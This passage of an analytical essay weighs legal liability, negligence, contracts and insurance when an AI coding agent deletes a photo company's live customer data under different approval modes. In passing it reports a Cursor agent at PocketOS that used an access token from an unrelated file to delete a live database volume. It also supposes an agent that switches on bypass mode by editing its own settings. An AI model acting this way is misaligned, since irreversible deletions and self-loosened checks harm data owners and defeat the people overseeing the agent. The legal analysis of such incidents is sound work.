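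AIUC-1, a standard the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote specifically for AI agents, comes closer. It covers activity logs, regular testing by outsiders and restrictions on unsafe tool calls. These are relevant to every mode, but the standard is not organised around modes, so a customer still needs to ask which mode the testers used and whether users can switch to a more autonomous one.

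A customer could put those questions into a purchase contract without waiting for either standard to change. The certificate or its supporting report would have to state the highest reachable mode, the modes the assessor tested and the product version. A certificate based on Manual mode would then not cover an engineer who had switched to auto.

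## Who is liable when an agent acts without approval?

Once the auditor has worked out what happened, the photo company's customers will want compensation. Suppose the company is in Germany, the deletion happens in 2027 and nobody kept a backup. Most of the customers stored family pictures, but a few are professional photographers.

The customers' simplest claim is against the company. It agreed to store their photos and lost them, and a business generally can't escape liability for breaking a contract by blaming the employee or tool it used to carry it out. The customers don't need to know whether the agent was set to require approval. They might also rely on the GDPR, which requires companies to protect personal data against accidental destruction and allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

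Victims without a contract are worse off. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported that it was legally unclear who was liable when an AI company's models broke into other businesses. The photo customers face similar uncertainty only if the photo company can't pay. If it does pay, the company faces the uncertainty instead, because it will want to recover the money from the agent's provider.

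### A claim against the provider

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The injured person doesn't have to be the buyer, so the photo customers could claim from the agent's provider without having dealt with it. Free open-source agents developed and supplied outside a commercial activity are exempt.

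The Directive covers only some of the losses in this case:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A family's only copies of its holiday photos | Yes |
| Photos that the family can download again for free | Usually not, because there is no financial loss |
| A wedding photographer's client files | No, because they are professional data |
| A hobbyist's pictures, which they also use to sell prints | No, because any professional use excludes the data |
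| The photo company's repair costs and lost business | No, because only people can claim, not companies |

The rule on mixed use is stricter for data than for physical property. If a defective product destroyed the hobbyist's camera, the Directive would cover the loss unless the hobbyist used the camera only for work.

Even a family with a valid claim might not receive much. The Directive covers financial losses, including the cost of restoring data, but a holiday photo has no market price. Compensation for its sentimental value depends on national law, and German law limits this mainly to cases such as injury to body or health. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the old €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies, which helps people with small claims.

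If the photo company compensates its customers, it or its insurer may be able to take over their claims and pursue the provider.

### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how the provider presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it, including when their concentration lapses. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. So if a provider knows that many users won't read every command, it can't rely solely on a manual that tells them to.

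The provider is also responsible for some later changes. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the provider replaced its reviewer model with a worse one on its own servers, it couldn't avoid liability by proving that the agent was safe when the photo company installed it. But it doesn't control another company's add-on merely because users can install one.

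Another company can become the manufacturer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the product and puts it on the market or into service. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must increase the risk or change the hazard. As under the AI Act, a company would probably meet this test by selling a version of the agent that answers its own approval prompts, but probably not by turning on a built-in bypass mode.

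### Evidence and presumptions

The customers have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Since they know almost nothing about how the agent works, the Directive gives them some help:

- If they show that their claim is plausible, the provider must disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. This could include its tests of how often users refuse dangerous commands.
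- If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customers only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The provider can rebut these presumptions. The customers may also have trouble getting the session log, which the photo company probably holds. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so suing both companies could make the log easier to get.

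If the agent was defective, a third party's mistake, such as the engineer's approval of the command, doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the photo company's customers. The provider may be able to recover part of the money from the company afterwards. A victim's own fault can reduce a claim, however, and the provider could more easily make that argument against Tassos M, who lost his own drive in turbo mode, than against the customers.

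### When and where the Directive applies

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no visible progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October. Januschewsky reports that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so until then an Austrian customer might have to rely on the old law, under which it was disputed whether software was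 a product.

The old rules also continue to cover products released before the new rules' start date, which makes it hard to tell which rules apply to an agent that updates every few days. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an existing product under the new rules. The Directive refers to substantial modifications, so a routine bug fix may not have that effect.

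In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that someone's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the wedding photographers, whose losses the product rules exclude, have to rely on their contracts and on national negligence law.

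The dispute has since reopened. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so it doesn't help the photographers.

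### California bars one excuse

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This rule applies to both the photo company and the provider, whichever mode the agent was in.

AB 316 doesn't make the provider or the photo company automatically liable. The customers would still have to prove negligence or another ground for their claim. The defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly to blame. The provider could point out that the photo company gave its agent the right to delete live data. The company could reply that the prompt didn't show which data the command would delete.

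A company cannot use the defence that its agent acted by itself, but it can still use the defence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The second defence could partly bring back the first, so courts will have to separate them. Unforeseeability becomes harder to argue as similar incidents accumulate, and a company whose agent had deletion rights can hardly call a deletion unforeseeable.

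Authorities elsewhere have rejected similar excuses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". That ruling concerned published text, not an agent's actions, but a provider that relies on users to check each command would be making a similar argument.

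### Was the choice of mode negligent?

Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful company would have done. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose the deletion causes losses of €2 million, and removing the agent's right to delete from the live store would have cost €240 (two hours at €120 an hour). The precaution was worth taking if it prevented a risk greater than 0.012%, or about one in 8,300. By this measure, the company was probably negligent in all three configurations.

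Choosing the wrong mode could be a separate mistake. Using bypass mode near live data is the hardest choice to defend, since switching to a reviewer model takes little effort. Choosing manual mode isn't clearly more careful than choosing auto mode, because the hired testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. A company that knew its own engineers approved everything would struggle to present their approval as a precaution.

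*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, because of published incidents, a company already "knows or ought to know" that agents can take unauthorised, irreversible actions. That seems right for deletions, given the cases at Replit and elsewhere. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards. This risks hindsight bias, so a company should record why it did or didn't require human approval before anything goes wrong.

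If a company takes every reasonable precaution and the agent still does damage, a victim who can sue only for negligence gets nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. The same concern led legislators to adopt liability without fault for defective products and, in Germany, for cars.

### What the contracts change

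Suppose the agent had ordered €40,000 of extra cloud storage instead of deleting anything. The company would probably have to pay, whichever approval mode the agent was in. In nearly every US state, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. Darapaneni and colleagues expect courts to treat an agent as its deployer's instrument, which would bind the deployer to orders within the agent's scope. This protects sellers, who can't see the buyer's settings. A company that wants to limit its agent's purchases should therefore enforce a spending cap, since a private instruction to the agent doesn't warn the seller.

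Neither the company that lost €40,000 nor a consumer whose agent bought the wrong thing could recover the money under the product liability rules, because the Directive excludes purely financial losses. Some businesses' terms also place this risk on customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by their own AI agents.

Agent providers do something similar for risky modes. In 2025, Claude Code displayed a warning before entering bypass mode, and users who went ahead accepted responsibility for everything that happened in that mode.

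Such a warning can't take away the photo customers' rights. They never agreed to it, and the Directive prevents contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The warning could help the provider in a dispute with the photo company, though a court might ask whether an engineer had the authority to accept it on the company's behalf. It would also be unreasonable to read it as covering every fault. An engineer who turns on bypass mode accepts that nobody will review the commands, but not that a bug will make the agent ignore a deny rule.

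Liability caps may matter more than warnings. Business software contracts often limit the provider's liability to a year's fees. If the photo company pays €200 a month for each of 20 engineers, the cap would be €48,000, or 2.4% of a €2 million loss. German courts review standard terms even between businesses, so such a cap might not protect a provider that was grossly negligent.

### Who could claim what in each configuration

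| Claim | A: the engineer approved | B: the reviewer model allowed it | C: bypass mode was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers against the company | Strong, because the company answers for its engineer | Strong, because using a model doesn't remove the company's duty | Strong, and gross negligence is easier to prove |
| Private customers against the provider | Possible if the prompt was defective | Possible if the reviewer model was defective | Weak, unless the mode was misleading or too easy to enter |
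| Company against the provider | Weak, unless the prompt broke a promise in the contract | Depends on what the provider promised about the model | Very weak if the provider gave a clear warning |
| Provider against the company, after paying customers | A share of the money, for the excessive permissions | A share for the permissions, but a smaller one if the model should have caught the command | The largest share, for the permissions and the mode |

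Configuration B gives the customers their best chance of a successful claim against the provider, because the provider's own software made the decision. But one mistake doesn't prove a defect, since the model may have had no information showing that the files were live. The claim would be stronger if the command clearly matched an entry on the model's published block list.

In the table, we assume that somebody at the company turned on bypass mode in C. If the agent had turned it on by editing its own settings, the case for holding the provider liable would be much stronger.

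### Can a failing approval prompt be a design defect?

In configuration A, the provider's best defence is that a person approved the command. The customers could reply that the approval prompt was defective, because the provider knew that people miss most of the dangerous commands and still presented the prompt as a safeguard. Foreseeable inattention supports the customers' argument, and so does the availability of a better safeguard, especially if the provider sells it.

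The Directive also requires courts to consider whether a product whose "very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A separately sold reviewer model would fit that description better than a prompt in a coding tool, because the tool's main purpose is to write code. But a court must consider all the circumstances, so it can still weigh the prompt's failure.

The provider can reasonably reply that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. It can also point out that the hired testers may have been less careful than engineers protecting their own systems, and that the photo company could have narrowed the agent's permissions.

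A low catch rate alone probably shouldn't make a prompt defective. The case for calling it defective is much stronger if the prompt also left out information that would have let a careful person refuse, such as the name of the live store. The customers would still have to show that a better prompt would probably have stopped the deletion, but an engineer who read "40,000 files, live customer store" would have had an obvious reason to stop.

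This approach could discourage testing if it penalised only providers that tested their approval prompts. The Directive partly avoids that problem. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so its own ignorance is not enough. Now that Anthropic has published its results, its competitors can't easily claim that the weakness of approval prompts was undiscoverable.

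### The engineer as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Blaming them protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

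The engineer in configuration A fits much of this description. Their only chance to intervene was to refuse the command, and they lacked the crucial fact when they approved it. A colleague had connected the two systems, an administrator had granted the deletion rights, and the provider had designed the prompt. Amazon's "user error" account of the Kiro outage shows how easily a company can attribute the result of several people's decisions to one person.

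Elish's idea would fit poorly if the prompt had clearly named the live store. An engineer who approved that prompt without reading it would have had real control and would deserve a good part of the blame. The idea is therefore a reason to ask what the approver could see and change, but it does not excuse everyone who clicks "Yes".

Employment law already protects the engineer from most of the cost. The employer normally pays the customers, and German courts limit how much the employer can then recover from an employee, usually to nothing for slight negligence and a share for ordinary negligence. But an incident report that records only "approved by user" could still damage the engineer's reputation and promotion prospects, which these limits don't protect.

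### Three ways to divide the loss

Some writers would place the loss on whoever uses the agent. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the end user "final responsibility" for choosing to use the whole chain of services. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the user would be the agent's "keeper" and strictly liable if they knew it was dangerous, but notes that users could hardly know this if the agent misbehaved only rarely and at random. The person who turns on bypass mode gets the convenience and usually knows the surrounding systems best, so there is a good case for making them, or their employer, pay in configuration C, though the case is much weaker if the provider made that mode the default.

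Other writers emphasize the provider's responsibility. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user's failure to intervene can't excuse a developer whose design hid what sub-agents were doing. That principle would also cover a misleading mode label. Providers set the defaults, can switch modes remotely and have data on how often their safeguards fail. They can also spread the cost of accidents across all their customers. But the provider couldn't know that the photo company's test database shared a file store with the live service. If the provider had to pay for every such loss, the photo company would have less reason to fix its permissions.

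A third approach bases liability on control over the specific risk. *Acting with AI* (2026) develops a version of this for agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Its test is whether the developer built particular features that let people understand and steer the agent at foreseeable high-risk moments. If the user had a meaningful way to review actions and knowingly chose an autonomous mode, that choice counts as "a user-authorized relaxation of control". The review has to be meaningful because someone who turns off a useless prompt gives up very little control.

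This is how it would divide responsibility for the photos:

| Risk | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| The test database shared the live file store | The company |
| The agent's account could delete live photos | The company |
| The prompt didn't show what the command would delete | The provider |
| The reviewer model missed a clear case of mass deletion | The provider |
| An engineer turned on bypass mode | The company, if it could have locked the mode |
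| An update changed the default without clear notice | The provider |

Looking only at who chose the mode would miss most of the parties involved in an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Brinsa, a Cursor agent running a Claude model was working in a test environment there in April 2026 when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS controlled where the token was, the cloud provider controlled what the token could do, and Cursor's harness ran the command.

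*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) raises a serious difficulty for existing liability law, which relies on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee harm. Agents weaken both, and in some cases nobody will have had much control over the specific action. Assigning liability by control still works reasonably well for the photo deletion, because people controlled the permissions, the prompt and the mode, even if nobody controlled the agent's reasoning.

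Its other weakness is that customers lack the time and evidence to establish who had control, and they shouldn't have to wait while two companies argue about a prompt. It would be fairer for the photo company to pay them first and then divide the loss with the provider according to control, much as a car owner's insurer in Germany pays the victim before pursuing the manufacturer. If the company is insolvent and the agent was defective, the provider should pay the customers directly. The Directive allows this for private data, but it wouldn't cover the wedding photographers.

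### Will insurance pay?

The photo company may be too small to pay €2 million, so its customers' compensation could depend on its insurance. Ordinary business liability policies in the United States often don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so they may not cover a deletion even when no AI is involved. Cyber or professional liability cover would be more useful.

Some insurers are also excluding losses that involve AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. For some professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI. If an exclusion applies to any loss "arising out of" AI, a person's approval in configuration A probably wouldn't restore cover, because the agent still wrote the command.

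In Europe, Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance covers data loss and software claims before the new product liability rules start. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns of possible gaps in existing cover.

A change of mode could cause trouble with an insurer even if the policy has no exclusion. If the photo company told its insurer that a person approves every deletion, and an update then made auto mode the default, the company's answer would no longer be true, although nobody there had changed anything. German insurance law can require policyholders to report an increase in risk that someone else caused. The company could argue that a reviewer model lowers the risk, but telling the insurer before a claim would be safer than arguing the point afterwards.
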